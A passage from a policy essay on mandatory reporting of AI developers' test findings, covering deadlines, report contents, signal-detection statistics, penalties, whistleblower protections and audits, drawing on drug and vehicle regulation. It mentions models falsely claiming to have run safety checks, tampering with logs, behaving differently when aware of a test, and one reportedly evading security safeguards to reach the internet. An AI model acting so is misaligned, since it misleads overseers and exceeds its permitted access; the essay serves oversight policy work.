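A short deadline can expire before the next working day. If a developer learned of a critical safety incident at 6 p.m. on Friday, January 15, 2027, New York's 72-hour deadline would expire at 6 p.m. on Monday, January 18, a federal holiday. Such a deadline is reasonable when AI agents are still inside another company's servers, but a test result about a model that has been on sale for two months can usually wait for a working day.

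A rushed report can also do damage. Staff who have to explain a result within days may settle on the first plausible cause, and the company may then feel obliged to defend it. Anthropic, for example, had to revise its first account of its hacking incidents. A longer deadline doesn't guarantee that reports will arrive on time, since about a tenth of expedited drug reports were late.

Developers can quickly describe what a model did, but they often need much longer to find out why. If a law sets one deadline for both, developers will either report the facts later than necessary or have to explain the behavior before they have had time to find its cause.

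### Reporting in stages

Drug companies report in stages. According to the FDA, after a trial sponsor first reports a suspected reaction, it sends any relevant new information within 15 days of receiving it. For a field alert about a faulty product, a company can give its first notice by telephone under the rule on eCFR. The EU's code of practice for AI also uses staged reporting for serious incidents.

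For a propensity finding, a law could require three reports:

1. A short notice within seven calendar days of the minimum facts. It would identify the model, the behavior, the test conditions and the count, and state whether customers or staff are using the model. The developer would not have to explain the behavior or accept that it is dangerous.
2. A follow-up within 15 calendar days of any important new result, such as a control test, a second cause or a sign that the test was faulty.
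3. A final account within 60 days of the short notice, with the developer's explanation and what it has done. A developer that plans to do nothing would give its reasons.

The hypothetical developer would send its short notice by February 8, a week after the repeat test and five weeks before the vehicle defect rule would require a report. The internal review ends on February 18, so its conclusions would be due by March 5. The final account would be due by April 9 and would include the managers' decision of March 8.

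If the managers had still not decided by April 9, the developer would have to file anyway, stating that the question was open and what it was waiting for. Some findings take longer than 60 days to explain, and the agency could allow more time. But the developer would have to ask for it, which is harder than postponing a committee meeting.

Staged reports work only if companies can safely send a notice that turns out to be wrong. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help people learn and hold companies accountable, because fear of fines discourages the openness that learning needs. Drug companies and carmakers can file a report without admitting fault, and AI developers would need the same protection. The agency could then reserve penalties for notices that are late or leave out known facts.

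Reporting in stages also creates extra work. At three reports per finding, the 300 findings a year imagined for ten developers would produce 900 documents, or more with several follow-ups. That is manageable if most short notices fit on a page and an official can close a finding as soon as the developer shows the test was broken.

### Deadlines tied to decisions

Some findings matter most just before the developer takes a step that would be hard to undo, such as releasing the model, letting it work on the developer's own AI research, or giving it wider access to the internet or company systems. A law could forbid the step until the developer has reported every open finding relevant to it. The developer would then have no reason to postpone the report, because that would delay the developer's own plans.

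Which findings matter depends on the decision being made. A tendency to give customers false assurances matters mainly for the decision to release the model. Log tampering and sabotage matter sooner, when the developer starts using the model internally. An attack on a forbidden target during a hacking test is relevant to whether the next test should have a live internet connection.

Developers already change their plans after finding behavioral flaws. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. If the reporting deadline were tied to such decisions, OpenAI would have had to report that behavior before it resumed training, even if it had not finished investigating.

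Such rules have two weaknesses. First, once a model is on sale, the developer may have no further decision to make about it, so findings that come after release still need a deadline in days. Second, frequent releases require frequent reports. A company that released four models in seven weeks would have to update its list of open findings about every 12 days. That would be tolerable if each list covered only what had changed since the previous model, but the agency would have little time to read each one.

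Lawmakers could gain that time by requiring a wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists speed limits among five principles for AI legislation. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research to build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves with less and less human help.

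Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait over time, and that he believes even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, calls the offer inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, in which case the waits would total only 84 days.

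For reporting, the wait matters mainly for what an agency can learn before it ends. If officials need two weeks to read a report and ask questions, the report must reach them by day 46 of a 60-day wait that starts when training ends. With a 14-day wait, it would have to arrive the day training ended.

Suppose the invented developer finishes training its next model on April 5, 2027, gets its first flag that day, and then takes as long over each step as it did in January. A 60-day wait before using the model for AI research would end on June 4. A report due five working days after the managers' determination, as for carmakers, would arrive around June 10, when the model might already have been in use for nearly a week. A quarterly report would arrive at the end of August. The short notice of the repeat test would arrive on May 6, four weeks before the 60-day wait ended but 17 days after a 14-day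 wait would have ended. Developers could gain some time by testing unfinished versions during training, although the model's behavior may change before training ends.

A fixed waiting period can also end before a serious question is resolved. Anthropic was more flexible when it postponed the start of training for its next model from November to at least January. The Straits Times reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. A law could likewise set a 60-day minimum and extend the wait until the developer has sent a final account of each serious finding or the agency has agreed to proceed without one.

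Research would continue during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model of how AI speeds up its own development. They found that a 60-day wait before each new model joined the research would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because the developer keeps using its best existing model, which is only slightly weaker. That older model helps build the next one during the wait, so the agency also needs any open findings about it before the wait begins.

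## What a report should contain and how patterns are found

Even a timely report is of little use if officials cannot tell what the developer tested or compare the result with others. Drug regulators ask for particular details for the same reason. According to a Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2005) article on FDA's advice to companies, a good case report includes the event, the drug's dose and lot number, how long the patient took it, and the patient's medical history. A propensity report needs equivalents of most of these, and some fields with no counterpart in medicine.

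### What the agency needs to know

A report should give the exact **model version**, which serves the same purpose as a drug's lot number. Waymo traced its school bus problem to one software release, and a report that named only "Waymo's software" would not have helped anyone find the cause. The report should also list the tools the model had and how much reasoning the developer allowed it, since both can change the result.

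The agency needs the exact wording of the **test setting and prompts**, because adding one sentence can cut a failure rate from 12 percent to almost nothing. It also needs the full records of the runs that went wrong and a random sample of the others. An official who reads only the 12 flagged records can spot false alarms but cannot find false statements that the automated judge missed.

A report should give the **number of runs and the rate** of the behavior, the number of separately written tasks, and a list of any other tests the developer ran for it. Without that list, the developer could run five versions of a test and report only the mildest result.

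**Signs of evaluation awareness** are most useful when the developer matches them to the outcome of each run. Suppose the invented model's written reasoning mentioned a test in 100 of the 400 runs, and only one of the 12 false statements came from those 100. The model would have made false statements in 1 percent of the runs where it mentioned a test and 3.7 percent of the rest. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, but it suggests that the overall figure of 3 percent may be too low. Readers couldn't see this difference if the report said only that the model seemed aware in a quarter of runs.

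**Attempts to reproduce** the behavior matter because they can make even one case persuasive. FDA's 2005 guidance for industry, *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, allows a single well-documented case to count as a safety signal, particularly after a "positive rechallenge", in which the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again. Doctors have good reason not to try this on purpose, but a developer can give a model the same prompt 100 more times in an afternoon without hurting anyone.

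The agency also needs to know **where the model is used**, including inside the company, and how many relevant tasks it performs. Most methods for finding patterns depend on this number of tasks, called the exposure count.

The developer should name **other models likely to share the flaw**, such as those it trained on the same data. Carmakers already send NHTSA a list like this by November 1 each year, covering the vehicles they sell abroad that are substantially similar to those they sell in the United States.

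Lastly, the report should give any **planned fixes** and their dates. A developer can change a model overnight without its customers noticing, so an official comparing complaints from March and May needs to know whether they concern the same software. NHTSA's 2023 proposals included reports on carmakers' remote software updates, possibly covering every update that fixes a bug or changes the steering or brakes.

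The invented developer might fill in the form like this, first in its short notice and then in its final account:

| Field | Short notice, February 8, 2027 | Added by the final account, April 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release of November 2, 2026, at its default settings | Corrected version of April 2 |
| Behavior | States that it ran required safety checks when it had not | No change |
| Test setting and prompts | 400 separately written tasks; prompts, the 12 records and 20 random others attached | Prompts for a reworded test attached |
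| Runs and rate | 12 of 400 (3%); probably between 1.7% and 5.2% | 10 of 400 in the reworded test |
| Evaluation awareness | Mentioned a test in 100 of 400 runs, including 1 of the 12 | Mentioned a test in 20 of the 400 reworded runs, including none of the 10 |
| Attempts to reproduce | Trial batch in January: 1 of 40 | Reworded test, as above; review found no fault in either test |
| Where in use | On sale since November 2; about 100,000 such tasks a day; also used by staff | No change |
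| Other models | Previous model and next one share training data; neither tested | Previous model: 2 of 400. Next model: first flag on April 5, full test due by April 29 |
| Planned fixes | None yet | Since April 2, software compares the model's claims with its log; retraining planned |

### Two published templates

The OECD has the closest thing to an international reporting form. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) narrowed 88 possible criteria to 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role in the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and the type of harm.

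A propensity finding would fit the form poorly. "Hazard" is one of the severity options, so the invented developer could file its 12 false statements as a hazard. It would then have to choose a type of harm, even though no harm has occurred. The system's name and version, the breadth of its deployment, the steps to reproduce the incident and the actions taken are optional. The form has no field for the number of runs, the rate or evaluation awareness.

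These gaps reflect the form's origins. Perset and colleagues drew their criteria from a scheme for classifying AI systems, two collections of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, none of which deals mainly with test results. They also wanted anyone to be able to submit a report, and a member of the public may not know which version of a model gave bad advice. A regulator could reasonably require developers, who do know the version, to report it, and the framework allows for such changes.

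*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a flaw report for third parties who find flaws in general-purpose AI and want to disclose them. An outside researcher can supply prompts, outputs and the number of runs, but usually cannot know how many customers use the model, which other models share its training data or what the developer plans to do. A form for developers has to add fields for this information.

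It would help if all these forms used the same names for the fields they share. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared two public collections of AI incidents and found only six fields in common: an ID, a title, a description, a date, the developer, and the deployer. They also found it hard to judge an incident's severity from either collection.

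### The proportional reporting ratio

An agency with thousands of reports needs a way to decide which ones to look into. Drug regulators often do not know how many people have taken a drug, so they compare the mix of complaints about it with the mix for other drugs, usually using a measure called the proportional reporting ratio. For AI, this measure would suit user complaints better than developers' own test findings, because users send far more reports.

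Let a be the number of reports on one model that mention a certain problem, and b the number of other reports on that model. Let c and d be the same two numbers for all other models. The ratio, as *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* defines it, is

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

Suppose an agency has 2,000 reports on one model, 40 of which complain that it falsely claimed to have finished its work. Of 20,000 reports on all other models, 100 make the same complaint. The shares are 2 percent and 0.5 percent, so the ratio is 4. Its 95 percent confidence interval is

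e^(ln PRR ± 1.96√(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)))

which here runs from about 2.8 to 5.8.

Analysts commonly look for a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which chance would rarely produce. The invented case has a chi-squared value of about 65, so it easily passes. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* adds a correction for making many comparisons at once. An AI agency would need one too, because checking 60 models for 30 kinds of behavior would take 1,800 comparisons, and about 90 would pass a 5 percent test by chance even if the models were all alike.

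The choice of comparison group can matter more than any of these thresholds. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* examined whether comparing a drug only with others in the same therapeutic area would give fewer false alarms. In the AI example, all 100 complaints about other models might concern coding agents, which account for 5,000 of the 20,000 reports. Companion chatbots aren't given work to finish, so they receive no complaints about lying that it was done. Compared only with other coding agents, the model has a ratio of 1, and the signal disappears.

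### Publicity and missing exposure counts

The ratio can also change even if the model stays the same. If a newspaper writes about the model's false claims and 60 more customers report them, they make up 100 of 2,060 reports and the ratio rises to 9.7. If the newspaper instead writes about a privacy leak and 3,000 people complain about it, false claims make up 40 of 5,000 reports. The ratio drops to 1.6, below the usual threshold, although customers are getting just as many false claims as before.

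A ratio of 4 also doesn't mean that the model makes false claims four times as often as others. Suppose it performed 40 million tasks while the others performed 50 million between them. Customers would then have reported one false claim per million tasks for this model and two per million for the rest. The model's ratio is high only because customers reported so few other problems with it, so an agency that relied on the ratio alone could investigate the better product.

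Even per-task figures include only what customers notice and report. An AI's false claim that it has finished a task is dangerous because it is easy to miss.

Companies that count more thoroughly can also look worse, as carmakers with better crash sensors do. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates the number of conversations in which AI systems encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among users in the United States. A search of the AI Incident Database found two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 figure came from only 12 entries, six of them about individual people, so a few entries that each covered many conversations must account for nearly all of it. One of these was based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

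### How NHTSA ranks possible defects

NHTSA's investigators use a risk matrix to decide which problems deserve a formal investigation. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) includes the generic version, and the agency has others for particular hazards, such as loss of steering. The row depends on how badly the fault could hurt someone and whether a typical driver would notice it in time, for example from a warning light or a strange noise. The column depends on the fault's rate over a set period. Red marks the highest priority and green the lowest.

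| Would the driver notice? | Possible injury | Frequency 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, or hardly | Severe or fatal | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| No, or hardly | Moderate | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Yes | Severe or fatal | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Yes | Moderate | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Not considered | Minor | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

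The matrix is well suited to assessing dishonest AI because it accounts for whether anyone would notice a problem. Two models might skip the same safety check on a car part. One admits it, so the engineer runs the check, while the other claims the check was fine. If a faulty part could kill someone and both models skip the check at frequency level 2, the honest model is rated green and the dishonest one red.

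NHTSA sets the frequency levels separately for each hazard, so it can treat a rare loss of steering as more urgent than a common rattle. An AI agency could likewise set separate levels for hacking and for overconfidence. When a flaw is found in a test, the agency could start from the flaw's rate in that test. NHTSA's staff also consider how many products a fault affects and whether it is becoming more common. An AI agency could use the exposure count for the first question and compare successive versions on the same test for the second.

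The matrix helps staff set priorities, but they still make the decisions. According to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*, an archived description, the agency doesn't need a fixed number of reports before it investigates. Writing down a method also doesn't ensure that staff follow it. DOT OIG's 2023 audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, made 12 recommendations after finding that the agency was not yet using its own method consistently.

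### Tracking AI incidents like a disease

Epidemiologists have long worked with late and incomplete reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to apply epidemiologists' methods to AI incidents. They defined six phases that a type of incident can go through: no known cases, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, a steady high level, a reduced level and rarity again. To decide which phase a type of incident was in, they adjusted incident counts for reporting delays, media attention and the amount of use.

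Abraham and colleagues used automated vehicles for their best test of whether news reports alone would have given the right answer, because California keeps unusually good records on these vehicles. Companies testing them on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. The researchers could therefore compare the state's collision records with the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports.

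The database would not have shown the same phases as the state's collision records. From January 2019 to February 2025, it recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12. When the researchers used each source separately to assign each month to a phase, the phases matched 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. That is an agreement score of 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

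Mileage data also changed how the totals could be interpreted. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, but the number per million miles appeared to fall. That apparent decline may have been due to chance, but readers could not have seen it from the totals alone.

Deepfakes, the study's other case, have no official incident records and no equivalent of mileage. The researchers instead used the number of "stars", or bookmarks, that people had given eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub. After this adjustment, the risk appeared to jump in March 2022, about a year before the number of reported incidents surged. The jump still appeared after several changes to the statistical settings. But the timing is less certain because people can star tools without using them and use tools without starring them.

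The researchers concluded that statistics should inform a panel of experts rather than replace it. To show what experts could add, they read the database's entries on automated vehicles and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's withdrawal. This is a weak test for two reasons. They had already seen the state's data, and, as they acknowledge, those events mark changes in how many vehicles were on the road rather than in how safe each one was.

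The public doesn't know how much general-purpose AI is used, much as with deepfakes, but the developers do. They bill many customers by usage and could report it far more easily than a carmaker can count miles. Adding one field to a form would give an AI agency usage data comparable to the mileage data these researchers got from California's reports.

### The Stanford design

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, set out a fuller plan for reporting harm from AI in use. The Stanford team reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems, surveyed 11 systems in health, transport and computer security, and arrived at five recommendations:

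- Start with a short, clear list of severe events, and add to it once the agency can handle the reports.
- Review the rules regularly, for example by giving them an expiry date.
- Combine penalties for silence with legal protection for honest reports.
- Require reports from the main developers, and accept voluntary ones from users and other companies.
- Share the data among agencies and, in some form, with the public.

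They would build on existing agencies where possible, so reports of failures in AI medical devices would go to FDA. They argue for a short list because vague duties produce reports nobody can use, as FDA found with cancer trials.

Propensity findings would fall outside this design, because a report must follow an event that has happened. Gailmard and colleagues consider that an advantage, because companies that report their own assessments of risk decide what counts as a risk, whereas they have less choice when they must report events. Their argument is somewhat persuasive against the summaries that frontier developers send to California. It is less persuasive against a form that records 12 false statements and 400 runs, with the prompts attached, because the agency can check the developer's opinion against the records. However, the developer would still choose which tests to run, whatever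 the form requires.

The Stanford team also admits that reports are hard to interpret without usage figures, and that people can report an event only if they recognize it as one. Both problems would affect a system for reporting test findings too, though developers should more easily recognize a behavior they were testing for.

### When there are only a few reports

The estimated 300 propensity findings a year from ten developers would average about five per new model. The proportional reporting ratio would be misleading for these findings. Suppose three of the five reports on one model concern false claims, compared with 30 of the 295 on all the others. The ratio would be 5.9, which passes all the usual thresholds. But the developer may simply test for false claims more often than its competitors do, in which case the ratio would flag the most careful company.

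With so few reports, an agency can read every one. It can then rank them with something like NHTSA's matrix and rerun the tests behind the most serious ones itself, for which it needs the prompts. It can also ask other developers to run the same test. NHTSA does something similar when it sends information requests to a manufacturer's competitors during an investigation.

A shared test avoids the main weakness of reports, which is that each developer looks for different things. If ten developers ran the same 400 tasks under the same conditions, and one model made false statements in 12 tasks while a competitor's model did so in three, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. The agency could make this comparison without knowing how many customers either model had, but it would need exposure counts to estimate how many people the problem affected. It would also have to keep some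 tasks secret, or developers might train their models on them.

Sometimes the evidence will be too thin to support an estimate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends giving none when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, for example from 10 cases to more than 1,000. An agency under pressure to publish a trend every year may find that advice hard to follow.

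### Whether anyone can read them

NHTSA's defects office had more than 90 staff in 2020. In 2019 it received 75,267 consumer complaints and more than 125,000 field reports and service bulletins, or about 2,200 documents for each employee. NHTSA opened 37 investigations that year. Software and statistical tests help sort the documents, but people still read the complaints daily.

An AI agency would need far fewer people to read developers' findings. If each of 300 findings took a specialist two days, three people could do the work. Rerunning 30 of the tests, at three weeks each, would occupy about two more. Handling complaints from the public would take a larger staff, with ten people needed for the 22,000 in the invented example if they worked at NHTSA's pace. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that finding people with the right skills would be a bigger obstacle than the number needed.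 The specialists would need to be able to run an evaluation and recognize a bad one, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

Governments have spent little on this. Gailmard and colleagues report that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a $10 million budget for fiscal year 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. They describe the states as worse off, with few technical advisers even for their legislatures. Yet state offices for emergencies and financial services receive the reports under the American laws on frontier AI.

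An emergency office can pass on a warning about a cyberattack without knowing much about AI, but it probably cannot tell whether 12 false statements in 400 tasks come from a dangerous model or a badly written test. A state could send this analysis to a federal center or share specialists with other states. Whoever does the analysis would need enough access to rerun the test on the model, including any version only the developer's staff can use.

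## Getting companies to look and to report truthfully

The main objection to making developers report test findings is that they might test less. A developer that never runs a test has nothing to report, and one that leaves an odd result unexplained may be able to claim it found nothing. A badly designed law could therefore leave everyone knowing less.

### Why a company might test less

Suppose a test costs $50,000 and has a 30 percent chance of revealing a flaw. Finding the flaw is worth $2 million to the developer, which can fix it before customers leave. On average the test gains the developer $550,000, so the developer runs it. Now suppose a law requires the developer to report the flaw, and the report costs it $2.5 million in delays, lawyers and bad publicity. The test now loses the developer $200,000 on average, so a developer that cares only about money won't run it.

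The developer could also run the test, fix the flaw and keep quiet. If the fine for silence is $1 million and the chance of getting caught is 5 percent, hiding a finding costs only $50,000 on average, and the test is profitable again. Lawmakers would have to raise the fine above $50 million to make hiding more expensive than reporting, but then the developer would do better not to test at all, since it can't be fined for hiding a finding it never made. To get both the test and the report, lawmakers have to require the test or make reporting cheaper.

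Developers are more likely to skip some tests than others. Customers dislike false assurances, so a developer has a commercial reason to test whether its model gives them. The developer gains less from learning that its model might tamper with logs or attack strangers' servers, because other people would bear much of the harm.

There is little direct evidence that reporting duties reduce testing, partly because nobody can count the tests a company decided not to run. Some indirect evidence comes from Ford, which collected no crash data from its BlueCruise cars, although it may have had reasons other than avoiding reports. There is better evidence that companies avoid firm conclusions. A 2008 General Motors training presentation advised staff not to write words such as "defect" and suggested "does not perform to design" instead. The presentation became public through NHTSA's 2014 settlement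 with the company over the ignition switch.

Drug sponsors, by contrast, reported too much. They could not skip trials to avoid finding side effects, because FDA does not approve a new drug without trials. An AI developer faces no such requirement and can skip a test for dishonesty.

Voluntary reporting is a weak alternative. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level required, and Google aimed to share information about models that reached certain dangerous capabilities. Neither commitment covered a model that merely tended to misbehave.

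### Making it cheaper to look

The most direct remedy is to **require certain tests**. The state AI laws do this indirectly, because a large frontier developer can be fined for breaking its own published safety framework. If the framework promises a test for log tampering before each release, skipping the test is a violation. But this also gives developers a reason to promise little. An agency could instead name the behaviors that every developer must test for and set a minimum number of runs, which would stop a developer from keeping its results imprecise by running 20 tasks instead of 400. Required tests can cover only dangers that someone has already thought of, so developers would still need a reason to look for others on their own.

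Lawmakers can also **require companies to report facts before anyone has concluded that there is a defect**. In its crash reporting order, NHTSA counts even unverified facts as notice and lists "test reports" among the possible sources. Under a rule like that, the duty to report doesn't depend on whether an engineer's memo contains the word "defect". The drawback is that the facts themselves become a liability, which gives companies more reason to avoid learning them. The rule therefore works best for tests that the developer has to run anyway.

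A third remedy is a rule that **a report is not an admission of fault**. Drug makers and carmakers already have this protection. Neither California's nor Illinois's AI law includes it, although both laws excuse statements about catastrophic risk that were reasonable and made in good faith, and neither lets private citizens sue under it. New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm, according to the text from the New York State Senate. Even with a non-admission rule, a plaintiff may be able to use the report to show when the company learned of a danger, and the company could still face bad publicity. Keeping the first short notice confidential would help with publicity but leave customers uninformed for a while.

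If these protections cut the cost of a report from $2.5 million to $1 million, the test in the example would again be worth running, with an average gain of $250,000. But the developer would still prefer to hide the result unless the expected fine exceeded $1 million.

**Outside evaluators who report directly** to the agency would make flaws harder to hide. If an evaluator found the 12 false statements and had to report them, the developer would gain nothing by keeping quiet. At present, an evaluator that reports against a developer's wishes risks losing its access and its next contract. A legal duty would at least spare it from having to choose whether to report. But developers could then stop inviting evaluators in, so the law would also have to require outside testing.

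### What silence could cost

The table compares the maximum penalties with annual revenue of $20 billion, which OpenAI's annualized revenue passed in 2025. The vehicle figures come from eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* (2026) and were current in August 2026.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reporting order and early warning rules | $27,874 per violation per day, up to $139,356,994 for a related series | 0.7% |
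| Vehicle safety law: knowingly false information in a certified report | $6,823 per day, up to $1,364,624 for a related series | 0.007% |
| California AI law | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois AI laws, from 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |

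The American drug rule has no equivalent figure. Withdrawing a drug's approval could cost its maker far more than any of these fines, but that is too drastic a response to one late report.

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, with annual revenue just over $500 million, takes in that much in less than a day. New York's legislature originally set the limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and reduced them to bring the law closer to California's.

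The gap between the penalties under the crash order and the state laws is smaller than it looks from the totals. A single crash report would have to be 36 days late before its maximum fine passed $1 million, and a company would need about 5,000 days of violations across all its missing reports to reach $139 million. The daily rate matters mainly because it gives a late company a reason to file today. Under the state laws, a developer that is a week late may face the same maximum as one that is a year late, although a court can consider severity.

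Another weakness in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is that every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty applies only to large developers. New York and Illinois copied this rule. A company with a very powerful model and $400 million in revenue therefore must report incidents but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

Penalties for vehicle makers can be substantial. In 2024 Ford agreed to a $165 million penalty over its handling of recalls, which NHTSA described as its second largest, after the one for Takata's air bags. Ford had to pay $65 million up front. NHTSA deferred another $55 million and tied the remaining $45 million to improvements at the company. An independent third party also oversees Ford's compliance, which may matter more than the fine when a company's records are the only evidence.

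Only the EU's fines are large enough to worry the biggest developers. Under *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu), the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incomplete or misleading information, or that refuses access to a model for an evaluation. For a provider with annual worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the 3% maximum would be $600 million. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), but it is less certain that it can use them well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget of the Commission's AI Office inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

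### Prison, and time to correct a mistake

The U.S. TREAD Act provides for penalties against people as well as companies. Anyone who lies to NHTSA or conceals information in required reports can be imprisoned for up to 15 years, three times the usual maximum for false statements to the federal government. Prosecutors must show that the person specifically intended to mislead the agency about a defect that had caused death or serious injury, and they can bring a case only if the Secretary of Transportation asks for one.

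Congress also exempted from this penalty anyone who corrects a false or missing report within a reasonable time, provided they did not know when they broke the rule that doing so would lead to an accident causing death or injury. Without this exemption, an employee who discovered in April that February's report was wrong would have a strong personal reason not to correct it.

The protection would transfer well to AI. Suppose the invented developer's engineers tell the agency that the 12 false statements came from a faulty test, then learn two months later that the test was sound. They should be able to correct the record without fear of punishment. Lawmakers would need to redefine the crime, though, because it applies only after a defect has killed or seriously injured someone. As written, a manager who deliberately hid a propensity finding would not face the 15-year penalty until the model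 did such harm. Lawmakers could extend the crime to hiding findings that the manager knew were serious, but prosecutors would then have to prove what the manager believed about harm that had not yet happened.

### Paying and protecting employees who speak up

Since 2015, US law has allowed employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers to claim a reward for original information about a serious vehicle defect or reporting violation. If the resulting penalties exceed $1 million, the informant can receive 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects. The largest known award went in 2021 to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had given NHTSA information about how Hyundai and Kia handled faulty engines. He received more than $24 million, the full 30 percent of the $81 million the two companies had paid.

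None of the three state AI laws offers a reward, and their fines are so low that copying the vehicle program would achieve little. The fine for a single California violation could never exceed that program's $1 million minimum. In New York, thirty percent of a $3 million fine would be $900,000, which might not compensate a senior AI researcher for risking their career and company shares.

California relies on protecting whistleblowers instead. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection. Any employee who reasonably believes that a developer has broken the law may tell the authorities, and the developer may not retaliate. Violations include failing to report an incident, making a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk or breaking a promise in the safety framework. "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing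 or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. Anyone who raises a concern gets monthly updates, and directors see the concerns and responses every quarter, except those about themselves. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that speaking up contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

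The gaps matter a great deal for test findings:

- Contractors and outside evaluation companies have no protection, although developers often use them to test models.
- It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term could include most of the security staff or only a few people on a safety team.
- The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high, and an engineer with one strange test result can rarely estimate whether a danger reaches it.
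- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.
- An employee can use the internal channel in good faith but needs reasonable cause for protection against retaliation, a higher standard.

An engineer who knows about the 12 false statements and thinks the state should know too would probably not be protected for reporting them. The broader protection does not apply because the developer has broken no law by keeping the finding to itself, and the narrower one probably doesn't because the finding is hard to link to a catastrophe. If California required developers to report such findings, withholding one would be a violation, and any employee could report it with protection, even if the whistleblower rules stayed the same.

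Illinois's law has similar protections and also lets covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency. New York's has none, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, but the state's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the general law already protects contractors as well as employees, and covers dangers to public safety that break no law, even when they threaten only one person.

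### Illinois's audits

An act published by the Illinois General Assembly requires large frontier developers in the state to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, but can require it to read documents on site and forbid copying. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

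The audit covers the section of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements, but not the separate section on incident reports. The framework must describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, so the auditor will examine that description. However, nobody has to check whether the developer reported the incidents it found.

An auditor could still come across a hidden propensity finding. If the framework promises a test for log tampering, the auditor can ask for the results and compare them with what the developer published, but the auditor has little reason to ask about a test the framework doesn't mention. Even a thorough auditor depends on the developer's records, and while the act requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, it has no similar rule for raw test results.

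### Finding what a company kept to itself

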